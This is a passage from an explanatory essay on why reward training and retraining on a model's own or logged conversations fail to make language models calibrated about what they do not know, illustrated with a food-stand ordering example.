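A reward for correct answers thus seems to preserve doubt where it helps the model find the answer. This falls short of calibration, which requires that statements made with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. A model could write "wait" at all the right moments and then state a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Mathematics problems also contain all the information needed to solve them, so the results can't show whether a reward would teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a hotel or a birth year. Vempala's argument that grading destroys calibration suggests that it would not.

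### Retraining without an outside signal

Suppose the food-stand model writes whole conversations, including the customers' replies. After it writes "cheeseburgers", it has the customer object 11.6% of the time, as customers do in the human transcripts. If a developer retrains it on these conversations, it will learn 11.6% again. Real customers would object half the time, but none took part in these conversations. Ortega and colleagues have this case in mind when they warn that relearning from a model's own text confirms its delusions.

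Filtering the conversations doesn't help if the grader has no access to the menu. A grader who prefers consistent stories will keep conversations in which the model mentions cheeseburgers and then a burger grill, and discard those in which it contradicts itself. Retraining then strengthens the link between a guess and the details that seem to confirm it.

Logs of conversations with real customers contain the missing information, but training the model to imitate them won't correct its answers. Developers often apply the fine-tuning loss only to the assistant's turns, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose the model answered "cheeseburgers" again after 83% of objections. Fine-tuning on those turns will teach it to do so 83% of the time, even though each log contains the objection that should have changed its answer. If the loss also covers the customers' turns, the model will learn that customers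 object to half of its guesses, much as the padlock network learned how often it failed. To change what the model says next, the developer has to add a judgement of its answers, such as a score for naming the right dish or an employee's note of what was on the menu.
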